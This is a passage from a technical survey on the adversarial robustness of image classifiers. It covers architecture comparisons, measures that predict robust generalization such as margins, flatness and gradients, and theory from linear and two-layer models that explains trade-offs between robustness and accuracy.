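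When all the weights were trained for 50 epochs, convolutional networks did best on every dataset. A ConvNeXt trained with TRADES did best overall, averaging about 66% accuracy across all the datasets and tests. This is good evidence against any general advantage for transformers, though it applies to networks of at most 90 million weights adapted to small datasets. The pretraining data also varied between networks, and the rankings combine adversarial robustness with clean accuracy and resistance to corruptions.

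The study also found that the choices interact. TRADES improved on plain adversarial training for convolutional networks and convolution-transformer hybrids, but made little difference for transformers. Adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places when the subsequent training lasted only five epochs, but the best of them came ninth when it lasted 50.

Shao and colleagues describe ConvNeXt as a convolutional network that copies many features of transformers, including GELU, layer normalization and dividing the image into patches, but leaves out attention. With ordinary training, it scored only 15.9% in their AutoAttack comparison, close to the older ResNet-50's score. The copied features may therefore help mainly during adversarial training, as GELU did in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

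*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that early claims for the robustness of transformers often rested on unfair comparisons, and notes that transformers are more fragile during adversarial training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that such comparisons mostly measure performance and do not analyse what attention does during adversarial training. A more direct test would replace only the attention layers of a transformer with convolutions, tune the recipe separately for each version, train both against a multi-step attack and compare them under AutoAttack.

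## Looking for one measurement that predicts robustness

Because design choices interact, researchers cannot add up their separate effects. Many have instead looked for a single quantity, computed from the trained network, that would summarize the choices' combined effect. Researchers could use it to compare any two networks, however differently they were designed and trained. The internal property it measures might also explain why one network is more robust than the other.

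Most candidates belong to one of four families. A margin measures how clearly the network prefers the correct class, for example as its probability for that class minus its highest probability for any other. Smoothness measures how little the output changes when the input changes slightly, as in local estimates of the Lipschitz constant. Flatness measures how little the loss changes when someone perturbs the weights. The loss on test images is a slightly different function of the weights from the loss on training images, so the bottom of a narrow valley in one may lie partway up the wall in the other. The last family uses the size of the loss gradient, with respect to either the input or the weights. (Local complexity and the effective number of features are also single numbers of this kind, but the comparison below did not include them.)

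### A test on 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of eight choices. They used three architectures (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-34-10) and four training methods (ordinary training, plain adversarial training, TRADES, and MART, which gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong). They also varied the number of attack steps (one or ten) and the batch size (four values), and trained with and without each of data augmentation, extra data, early stopping and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). AWP perturbs the weights as well as the images during training, to favour flat solutions.

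Ordinary training has no attack steps to vary, and each of the other three methods comes in two versions, so there are seven combinations of method and steps. The remaining five choices can be combined in 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 ways, so the total is 3 × 7 × 64 = 1,344 networks.

The main target was the robust generalization gap under ten-step PGD at 8/255, which ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. To compare each measurement μ with the gap g, Kim and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation:

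$$\tau=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{sgn}(g_i-g_j)\,\mathrm{sgn}(\mu_i-\mu_j)$$

For each pair of networks, the product is 1 if the network with the higher measurement also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The average, τ, is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, a τ of 0.79 means that the two rankings agree on about 90% of the pairs. The table shows some of the results, with every measurement taken on training images.

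| Measurement | τ with the gap | τ with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Probability margin, clean images | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Change in output under attack (higher is less smooth) | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Loss increase under random weight changes (higher is sharper) | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Loss increase under worst-case weight changes (higher is sharper) | −0.07 | 0.18 |
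| Size of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.17 |

For each design choice, Kim and colleagues then took groups of networks that differed only in that choice, calculated τ within each group, and reported the average and standard deviation across groups.

| Choice varied | Options | Margin on attacked images | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | 0.59 ± 0.53 | −0.36 ± 0.56 |
| Training method | 4 | 0.80 ± 0.14 | −0.29 ± 0.36 |
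| Attack steps | 2 | 0.84 ± 0.55 | −0.62 ± 0.78 |
| AWP | 2 | 0.61 ± 0.69 | −0.31 ± 0.74 |
| Batch size | 4 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | −0.40 ± 0.45 |
| Data augmentation | 2 | 0.62 ± 0.65 | −0.51 ± 0.65 |
| Extra data | 2 | 0.61 ± 0.68 | −0.45 ± 0.70 |
| Early stopping | 2 | 0.59 ± 0.71 | −0.50 ± 0.69 |

They conclude from the large standard deviations that no measurement estimates the gap reliably. But part of the spread comes from the small size of the groups. A choice with two options gives groups of two networks, and the correlation within each group can only be 1 or −1, apart from ties. For attack steps, an average of 0.84 means that about 92% of the pairs agreed, even though the standard deviation is 0.55. The spread is more informative for batch size, where each group has four networks. The input gradient's correlation must have been zero or changed sign in some of those groups.

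A check on more than 100 public RobustBench models, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, gave similar results for margins and input gradients. Relying on PGD seems to matter little for the gap. Kim and colleagues recalculated the gap with AutoAttack for 30 of the public models, and the AutoAttack and PGD values were almost proportional for all but two models.

### Why the best predictor is less useful than it looks

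The correlation of 0.79 between the margin and the gap arises partly from how the two are defined. A network's margin on an image is positive exactly when its prediction is correct, so the average margin on attacked training images is close to a smoothed version of robust training accuracy, which is used to calculate the gap. Some networks classified every attacked training image correctly, but none exceeded 65% on test images, so every network with a perfect training score had a gap of at least 35 points. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss under attack, the margin's correlation with the gap fell to 0.13.

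The input gradient did best in that comparison, with a correlation of −0.35. The negative sign is surprising, because networks with larger gradients had smaller gaps. A likely reason is that overfitting can make the gradient on training images tiny, since a network that has memorized those images is very confident about them.

The gap is also a poor target to minimize, because a network can have a small gap without being robust. One network in seven had ordinary training, and the gap for such networks is usually close to zero because they are not robust even on their training images. The smoothness row in the first table shows the same problem across the whole collection. Smoother networks tended to have larger gaps but also higher robust accuracy on test images, so minimizing the gap alone would tend to select less robust networks.

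Builders usually want to know robust test accuracy, which is harder to predict than the gap. Kim and colleagues fitted linear formulas to the networks that had learned to resist attacks on their training images. Each formula combined the training loss under attack with one other measurement. The formulas explained 86–91% of the variance in the gap, but at most 48% in robust test accuracy.

### Simpson's paradox

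Pooling groups of networks can erase or reverse a trend that holds within every group, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose three networks trained with early stopping score 1, 2 and 3 on some measurement and have gaps of 15, 10 and 5 points, while three trained without it score 4, 5 and 6 and have gaps of 50, 45 and 40. Within each group, a higher score always goes with a smaller gap, so τ is −1. Pooling the networks gives 15 pairs. The higher score goes with the smaller gap in the six pairs within groups but with the larger gap in the nine pairs across groups, so τ is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. A researcher who trusted the pooled trend would look for a low score, but within each group the lowest score goes with the largest gap.

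Kim and colleagues measured the product of the layers' largest singular values, which is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a simple stack of layers. Across all 1,344 networks, this product had a correlation of −0.13 with the gap. When only one design choice varied, the average correlation was positive for every choice except architecture. Differences between architectures therefore seem to produce the negative overall correlation, though all these correlations are weak.

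Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a clearer reversal in non-adversarial generalization. They studied 54 contest networks trained on photographs of house numbers. A measure based on the same singular values tended to rise with test accuracy among networks of equal depth, but fell as accuracy rose when they pooled the depths. A second measure, based on the shape of the distribution of singular values, showed the opposite pattern.

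To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues also calculated τ with one choice held fixed and the others free. One measure based on the size of the weights had a correlation of 0.18 overall but 0.37 within a single architecture, because its typical values differ widely between architectures. Another, the thickness of the decision boundary, worked well only for plain adversarial training. But this method still pools models that differ in the other seven choices, so it can miss reversals too.

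### Flat minima and overfitting

The strongest case for flatness came two years earlier, from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many methods and settings, and measured

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(w+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

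where ν is a random change to the weights w. This is the average rise in the loss under attack when the weights move, so a low value means a flat minimum. The change to each layer can be up to half the length of that layer's weights, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant does not affect the result if the network's function stays the same. The measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images. A version that used the worst change to the weights instead of random ones reached only 0.54.

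Kim and colleagues included the random version and still concluded that flatness is a poor indicator. Their results partly agree with those of Stutz and colleagues, since sharper minima went with lower robust accuracy in their networks too (τ = −0.42). But sharper networks had a smaller gap in their collection and a larger one in that of Stutz and colleagues. The mix of networks probably explains part of this difference. When Kim and colleagues left out networks with a high training loss under attack, the correlation between sharpness and the gap weakened from −0.36 to −0.15.

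Much of the link between flatness and robustness seems to come from overfitting late in training. Stutz and colleagues sorted their main methods into three groups by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training, which is also when they measured flatness:

| Group | Loss increase under random weight changes | Robust accuracy at the end | Robust accuracy with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
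| Most robust | 0.40 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Middle | 0.69 | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Least robust | 1.21 | 39.0% | 45.6% |

With early stopping, the least robust group becomes more robust than the middle one and nearly as robust as the best. Flatness at the end of training is therefore a good indicator of how far a network has overfitted, but a poor predictor of which method works best with early stopping.

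### Changing flatness without changing a prediction

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for the sharpness of the last layer at a single image:

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j \hat{y}_j(1-\hat{y}_j)$$

where w contains the last layer's weights, φ is its input and ŷ_j is the probability of class j. The sum approaches zero as the network becomes certain. For example, if there are two classes and their logits differ by 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 and the sum is 0.21. Multiplying w by 5 raises the difference to 10 and ‖w‖² by a factor of 25, but the sum falls to about 0.00009. Overall, κ falls by a factor of more than 90.

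This scaling doesn't change any predicted label, so true robust accuracy stays the same. Walter and colleagues used it to make trained networks flatter without retraining. Under a weak attack, the loss of the flatter versions rose less near each image but eventually rose sharply. They conclude that flatness gives only local protection. Flatness around an image is also not evidence that the prediction is right. When they followed an ordinary PGD attack step by step, sharpness peaked near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, because the attacked image ended up where the network was confidently wrong.

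Walter and colleagues also used their formula to derive a radius within which the loss is guaranteed to rise by no more than a set amount. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this guarantee fails. It assumes that training to a minimum makes the slope of the loss zero at each image, but training only makes the average slope zero. In Opazo's counterexample, the input x = 1 appears three times in the training data, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, so the slopes average to zero although none of them is zero. Moving x to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023, over 210 times what the formula allows.

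Opazo found a second problem, which is that adding the same vector to every class's weights can make κ arbitrarily large without changing the probabilities, because all the logits shift equally. This distortion was small in trained CIFAR-10 networks, but rewriting the same classifier in a standard form where one class's weights are zero doubles κ on average.

### Newer single-number scores

Sensitivity to confidence also affects a newer proposal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, measure how quickly the predicted probabilities can change as the input moves, using the largest eigenvalue of

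$$F(x)=\sum_k p_k\,(\nabla_x\log p_k)(\nabla_x\log p_k)^{\top}$$

When a network is nearly certain, this eigenvalue can be tiny even if the decision boundary is close. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison covers four networks, which make only six pairs. The score ordered four of the pairs the same way as the success rate of the PGD attack did, and five the same way as the success rate of another attack, CW. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because they had trained the networks against a different attack. Their theory ranked VGG16 second from last for robustness, but the network came first on every measure.

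*Auto-ART* (2026) reports a τ of 0.82 between RDI, a score computed without attacks, and accuracy under AutoAttack. This is a better test because the networks come from the top of RobustBench and differ little in robustness, but there are only ten of them. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) finds that its own score correlates with errors under PGD and a one-step attack. None of these results comes from networks whose design choices the researchers varied systematically.

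### Predictors that are not causes

A measurement can be a reliable predictor without being a cause. For example, dividing all the logits by a large constant shrinks the probability margin on every correctly classified training image but doesn't change the true gap. The margin predicts the gap because overfitting affects both.

An experiment that acts on the measurement during training is more informative, but it needs a careful control. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, combine the size of each layer's weights W_k with the curvature of the loss:

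$$\mathrm{WCI}=\sum_k\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}$$

Here H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to W_k. In ResNet-18 networks trained on three image datasets, the index rose and fell with the gap during training. Xu and Zhang then adjusted the learning rate whenever the index exceeded a threshold. On CIFAR-10, this raised final robust accuracy from 46.35% to 52.98%, but raised the best checkpoint's accuracy only from 53.04% to 53.80%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from avoiding late overfitting.

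Thresholds from 10 to 100 worked about equally well, so the benefit may have come from the changes in learning rate rather than from the index. Repeating the same learning rates on a fixed schedule, without calculating the index, would test this. It would also save the large amount of computation needed to estimate the second derivatives.

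## Linear models as stand-ins for deep networks

In a proxy model, researchers can vary one parameter, hold everything else fixed and derive a formula for the effect on robustness, which is rarely possible in a deep network. They can often also see from the formula why the effect occurs. The simplest proxy is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value x_i by a weight w_i and adds the products to get a score w·x. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative.

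Replacing a deep network with a linear classifier removes depth and learned features. A linear classifier has no layers through which small errors could grow, and it can only reweight its input values. It also has no real counterpart to activation functions or normalization layers. The parameters that do carry over are mostly training settings, such as the amount of data, the perturbation budget used in training, the penalty on the weights and the learning rate.

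### The worst shift of a linear score

An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, which is the sum of the products w_iδ_i. Under an L∞ budget, no δ_i can be larger than ε in size, so no product can exceed ε|w_i|. The attacker reaches this limit for every input value at once by giving each δ_i size ε and the same sign as w_i. The largest possible shift is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

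For a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the attack shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, the typical shift is only 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017. An image with a score of 0.5 is safe from the random change but not from the attack, although both change every value by the same amount.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) shows that, in general, an attacker can flip the prediction when ε‖w‖ is at least |w·x|, where ‖w‖ is measured in the dual of the norm that limits the attack. The dual of L∞ is L1, and the dual of L2 is L2. Doubling every weight doubles both sides, so the overall scale of the weights doesn't matter, but their distribution does. A classifier that uses only 30 of the 3,072 inputs, with weights of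 about 0.1, has the same L2 norm as the one above. Its L1 norm is a tenth as large, so an L∞ attacker can shift its score by only about 0.095.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Spreading weight over many inputs makes a classifier vulnerable but can also make it accurate. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification problem in which robustness and accuracy conflict. The label y is +1 or −1. One reliable feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

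With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Classifying by the sign of this average is 99.9% accurate. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature toward the wrong class. This changes the average's mean to −0.03y and cuts accuracy to about 0.1%. The attack hardly changes the reliable feature, which has a value of 1 or −1.

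Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − a, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,a$$

When p is 95%, the limit is 19a, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. The proof works because the attacker can make the weak features look exactly as they would for the other class, so a classifier that uses them to gain accuracy on clean inputs loses that accuracy under attack.

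They also show that when the weak features are slightly stronger (η = 4/√d), ordinary training gives a linear classifier over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both by ignoring the weak features. A weak feature with weight w adds wη on average to the correct side of the score, but the attacker can subtract wε. Once ε exceeds η, the attacker can subtract more than the feature adds on average, so adversarial training sets its weight to zero.

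The limit on robust accuracy comes from the data distribution, so it applies to deep networks as well as linear models, however much training data they have. It therefore can't explain why one architecture is more robust than another. It is also unclear whether photographs resemble this distribution. If they did, people couldn't recognize objects both accurately and robustly, as they seem to. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore fragile features that networks use.

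Another objection concerns what counts as an adversarial example. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro call an attack consistent only if it leaves the true score, and hence the probability of each label, unchanged. The attack on the weak features is not consistent, because even an ideal observer who saw the changed input would usually choose the wrong class. When the true labels also come from a linear rule, a consistent attack can use only the part of w that is perpendicular to the true weights. If the cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.9, that part is 44% of w's length, so a consistent L2 attack needs a budget about 2.3 times as large as an unrestricted one. Ordinary robust accuracy can therefore overstate how often a classifier fails when the label probabilities have not changed. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 illustrate this problem.

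### Testing the trade-off on images

Tsipras and colleagues tested their explanation on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens, with an L∞ budget of 0.2 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold, and cut ‖w‖₁ from 41.1 to 13.7. Accuracy on attacked test images rose from 15.0% to 74.7%. (The clean test accuracy they list for the adversarially trained classifier, 70.05%, must be an error, since an attack cannot raise accuracy.)

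They then removed the weakly correlated pixels and trained a classifier on the rest in the ordinary way. When few enough pixels remained, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. The experiment is good evidence for the proposed cause, at least in a linear classifier, because it changes the available features without using adversarial training.

In deep networks, the evidence is less direct. Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several L∞ budgets and attacked it with PGD at the same budgets:

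| Budget | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The ordinary network's clean accuracy was 92.20%, so training at 8/255 lowered it by 12.6 points. The theory predicts a drop, but much of this drop was probably avoidable, since the best RobustBench model at the same budget is more accurate on clean images than the ordinary network here. A small network or too little data can also make robust training reduce clean accuracy, and we can't tell from the table how much of the drop is due to these causes and how much to fragile features.

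*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness across 18 ImageNet networks. According to one of its fitted formulas, the L∞ distance an attack needs falls from 0.046 for a network with 60% accuracy to 0.016 for one with 80%. These networks differ in much more than accuracy, so confounding is a serious problem.

### Exact answers in high dimensions

The Tsipras model assumes unlimited data, so it can't show how the amount of data or the details of training affect robustness. Classical statistics often fixes the number of dimensions d and lets the number of samples n grow, so the learned weights usually converge to their ideal values. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so newer theory lets n and d grow together at a fixed ratio n/d. The learned weights then stay imperfect however large n and d become, but random differences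 between training sets average out, so the errors can be calculated exactly.

These calculations work because a few summary numbers determine the errors. Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussian values with equal variance, and the true label is the sign of w*·x for some true weights w*. The clean error of a linear classifier with weights w is then the angle between w and w*, divided by 180 degrees. If the cosine of that angle is 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees and the error is 14%. The extra error under attack also depends on the ratio of w's dual norm to its L2 length. A researcher can find these numbers by solving a small set of equations instead of training a classifier with thousands of weights. In the studies below, the results closely match simulations, often ones with only about 1,000 dimensions.

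The theory usually assumes Gaussian inputs, but photographs are not Gaussian. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, defend the assumption by citing evidence that the errors of linear models often depend little on the exact distribution of the inputs. That evidence doesn't show whether a deep network behaves like a linear model.

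### Data per parameter

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, isolated the number of training examples per parameter, n/p. In regression the model predicts a number, here y = x·θ₀ plus noise, where θ₀ contains the true weights. An L2 attacker can always increase the size of the prediction error by ε‖θ‖, so adversarial training minimizes the average of

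$$\big(|y-x\cdot\theta|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2$$

Even with unlimited data, the best weights for the adversarial loss are smaller than the true ones. In one of their settings, where ε is 0.5 and the noise and the true signal are equally strong, the true weights give an ordinary error of 1 and an adversarial error of 2.05. Halving every weight raises the ordinary error to 1.25 but lowers the adversarial error to 1.76.

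With limited data, the same shrinkage can also improve ordinary predictions. Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarial training with a small or moderate budget lowered the ordinary error when n/p was below 1. When n/p was 10, small budgets had almost no effect and larger ones raised the error. A likely reason is that a model with little data fits noise, and smaller weights reduce the damage. With plenty of data, the model fits little noise to begin with, so shrinking the weights mostly moves them away from their true values.

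Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it with the full datasets. This agreement is encouraging, but Javanmard and colleagues knew of these experiments and set out to explain them, so they did not predict the results in advance.

The theory also describes how model size affects error. Without an attack, the ordinary error peaks when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples, then falls again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent. A larger training budget moves the peak toward larger models. But a linear model has one weight per input value, so making it larger also changes the data, whereas widening a deep network does not. These results are therefore a poor guide to the effect of width in deep networks.

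### Which features to defend

In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) studied classification with inputs divided into blocks. They could set each block's usefulness (how strongly it relates to the label) and robustness (how much of that relationship survives an attack). They isolated one design parameter, how strongly training defends each block.

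When all the features were of one type, the effect of adversarial training on both clean and robust error shrank toward zero as the amount of data grew, at least as fast as d/n. In regression, by contrast, the trade-off survives unlimited data. The results differ because shrinking all the weights by the same factor changes every prediction in regression but none in classification, which depends only on the sign of the score. To affect a classifier, adversarial training has to move weight from some features to others, which gives no benefit when the features are all alike and there is enough data.

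Suppose the label is the sign of x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ of 0.1. The two features matter equally for the label, but a perturbation of a given size changes x₂ ten times as much relative to its standard deviation. A classifier with the true weights, 1 and 10, is always right on clean inputs, but an L2 attacker with a budget of 0.1 cuts its accuracy to 48%. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 75% of the time on clean inputs and 71% under the same attack.

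Tanner and colleagues derive the same pattern in high dimensions, where defending the less robust block more strongly raised clean error but reduced the additional error caused by attacks. They prove that, under certain conditions, this defence lowers total error under attack if the attacker's budget is small enough. Defending every feature equally also worked well, because it has the most effect on the features that are easiest to attack. They report similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where equal defence and defence in inverse proportion to each direction's variance were both effective.

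When an attack mainly targeted directions unrelated to the label, strong enough adversarial training removed nearly all of the added error without reducing clean accuracy. The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy came from directions that help determine the label, for which there was a single best training budget. If the same holds for deep networks, the clean accuracy lost by making them robust would depend on how much of the attack uses features the network needs. To test this, researchers would have to identify those features, and the current tools for doing so are unreliable.

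### Matching the penalty to the attack

Because an L∞ attacker's power depends on ‖w‖₁, a penalty on the L1 norm should help more against such attacks than the usual penalty on the squared L2 norm. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues compared penalties by adding λΣ|w_i|^r to the adversarial loss and varying r, where r = 1 gives the L1 penalty and r = 2 the usual one. They tuned the strength λ separately for each penalty so that a poor choice of λ would not distort the comparison.

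Against L∞ attacks, the L1 penalty did better when data were scarce and the attack budget was large. With one training example per dimension, the best r moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grew. For attacks that can move some features further than others, the best penalty was again the one that matched the attacker's dual norm.

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues infer that regularization matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. They note that much of the regularization in deep learning is implicit in the architecture, the training algorithm and the stopping time. For example, gradient descent on a linear classifier with no explicit penalty behaves as if it had an L2 penalty that weakens as training continues, so stopping early would preserve some of that penalty.

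Rice and colleagues found that early stopping helps, and Pang and colleagues found that weight decay has a large effect. Both results fit this inference, but neither tests the more specific claim about matching the penalty to the attack. Both studies used L∞ attacks, but Pang and colleagues varied only the strength of the L2 penalty. It is also unclear which weights of a deep network an L1 penalty should apply to, because the attacker exploits the gradient with respect to the input, which depends on all the layers.

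### The learning rate

The results so far describe where training ends. In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) calculates the path training takes, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of the learning rate. The main case is again linear regression under L2 attacks, with a new example at every training step.

With noiseless data and no attacker, any constant learning rate below a known threshold brings the weights steadily closer to the best solution. Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this in adversarial training. Even at the best robust weights, the attacker gives almost every example a nonzero error, so each step moves the weights away from them. The learning rate therefore has to fall as training approaches the solution.

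Adversarial training in this model follows nearly the same path as ordinary regression with a changing learning rate and a changing L2 penalty. If γ is the chosen learning rate and q is the length of the weights divided by the typical prediction error, the effective values are

$$\gamma_{\text{eff}}=\gamma\,(1+c\,\varepsilon q),\qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+c\,\varepsilon/q}{1+c\,\varepsilon q},\qquad c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$$

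With ε = 0.5 and q = 1, the effective learning rate is 1.4γ and the penalty is 0.46. If the predictions improve until q = 10, the effective rate rises to 5γ and the penalty falls to 0.06. The effective rate can therefore grow much larger late in training even when the schedule looks constant.

If q settles to a fixed value, training multiplies the true weight along each direction by v/(v + λ_eff), where v is the variance of the data in that direction. With a penalty λ_eff of 0.46, a direction with variance 1 keeps 68% of its weight, while one with variance 0.01 keeps only 2%. As in the two-feature example, adversarial training nearly removes the features that a small perturbation can most easily reverse.

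The result of training also depends on the size of the budget, ε. With noiseless data, equal variances and a very small learning rate, training ends at the ordinary solution if ε is below about 0.80, so robustness doesn't reduce ordinary performance. If ε is above about 1.25, training shrinks every weight to zero. But in the noisy regression of Javanmard and colleagues, any budget above zero makes the best weights smaller. Whether a small budget reduces ordinary performance therefore depends on the noise in the labels, which differs between real datasets.

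Sabelli checks these results on synthetic data. They are consistent with the sensitivity of deep adversarial training to the learning rate. But a model trained on a new example at every step has no training set to memorize, so it cannot reproduce the overfitting that Rice and colleagues found.

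## Two-layer networks, random features and kernels

Adding one hidden layer to a linear classifier gives the model

$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

where φ is the activation function, w_j contains the incoming weights of hidden neuron j, b_j is its constant and v_j is its weight in the output. Training can now turn each w_j toward a useful direction in the data. The mathematics is harder, though, so most of the results below rely on artificial data, very small training steps or a hidden layer that stays fixed.

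### Two networks for the same clusters

Suppose the inputs form K clusters whose centres μ₁, …, μ_K are orthogonal unit vectors. Each input is a centre plus small random noise. Half the clusters belong to the positive class and half to the negative class, and the training labels give only the class, not the cluster. Any two centres are √2 apart, so no classifier can resist L2 perturbations much larger than about 0.71, which is enough to move an input halfway to a cluster of the other class.

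Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, compare two ways of classifying such data. The first needs only one neuron per class, which points along the sum of that class's centres:

$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\in +}\mu_k\cdot x\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\in -}\mu_k\cdot x\Big)$$

The second has a separate neuron for each cluster. Both are almost always right on clean inputs, but the first is far more fragile.

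With 100 clusters, 50 positive and 50 negative, an input x at the centre of a positive cluster has a product μ_k·x of 1 for its own cluster and 0 for the other 99, so F is 1. An attacker can lower the product by 0.012 for every positive cluster and raise it by 0.012 for every negative one with a perturbation of length 0.012 × √100 = 0.12. The sum over positive clusters falls to 1 − 50 × 0.012 = 0.4 and the sum over negative clusters rises to 50 × 0.012 = 0.6, so F becomes −0.2 and the prediction flips. In general, the attack succeeds once the perturbation is longer than 1/√K, so the network becomes more fragile as the number of clusters K grows.

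A network with one neuron per cluster can resist this attack. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, construct one in which each neuron computes ReLU(2μ_k·x − 1). After the same perturbation, the neuron for the input's own cluster still outputs 0.976. The others receive at most 2 × 0.012 − 1, which is negative, so they output zero and the small changes don't add up. Vardi and colleagues prove that no perturbation shorter than a quarter of the input's length can change this network's classification. The network has the same form as the fragile one, so a two-layer ReLU network can be robust on this data.

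### Why training finds the fragile network

Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and the implicit bias of the training algorithm determines which kind it reaches. Vardi and colleagues build on a known result about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once a two-layer ReLU network classifies every training example correctly, further training on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles. It settles on a solution that meets the first-order conditions for the problem

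$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge 1\ \text{for every } i$$

where θ contains all the weights and y_i is +1 or −1. Roughly, training looks for the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

Both networks output exactly 1 or −1 at every cluster centre, but a preference for small weights favours the averaging network. A neuron's effect depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. For a given product, the sum of its squared weights is smallest when the two are equally long, when it equals twice the product. With 100 clusters, the averaging network has two neurons, each with incoming weights of length √50 when the outgoing weight is 1, so its squared weights can total as little as 4√50, or about 28. The robust network needs 100 neurons, each with incoming weights of length √5 counting the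 constant, so its minimum total is about 447.

In a linear classifier, the smallest weights that satisfy these constraints also put the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest example, so this bias would help against L2 attacks. In a network with a hidden layer, minimizing the weights does not necessarily maximize that distance.

Vardi and colleagues prove that every solution meeting the first-order conditions is fragile when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. A single perturbation, proportional to the sum of y_i x_i over the training set, flips the predicted label of every training example when subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. The result holds for any width and any starting point. Because the perturbation depends only on the data, it transfers between all networks that training might reach. The theorem requires fewer training examples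 than input dimensions, unless only a few examples lie exactly at the margin. In experiments, though, the same perturbation still changed almost all the predicted labels in much larger datasets.

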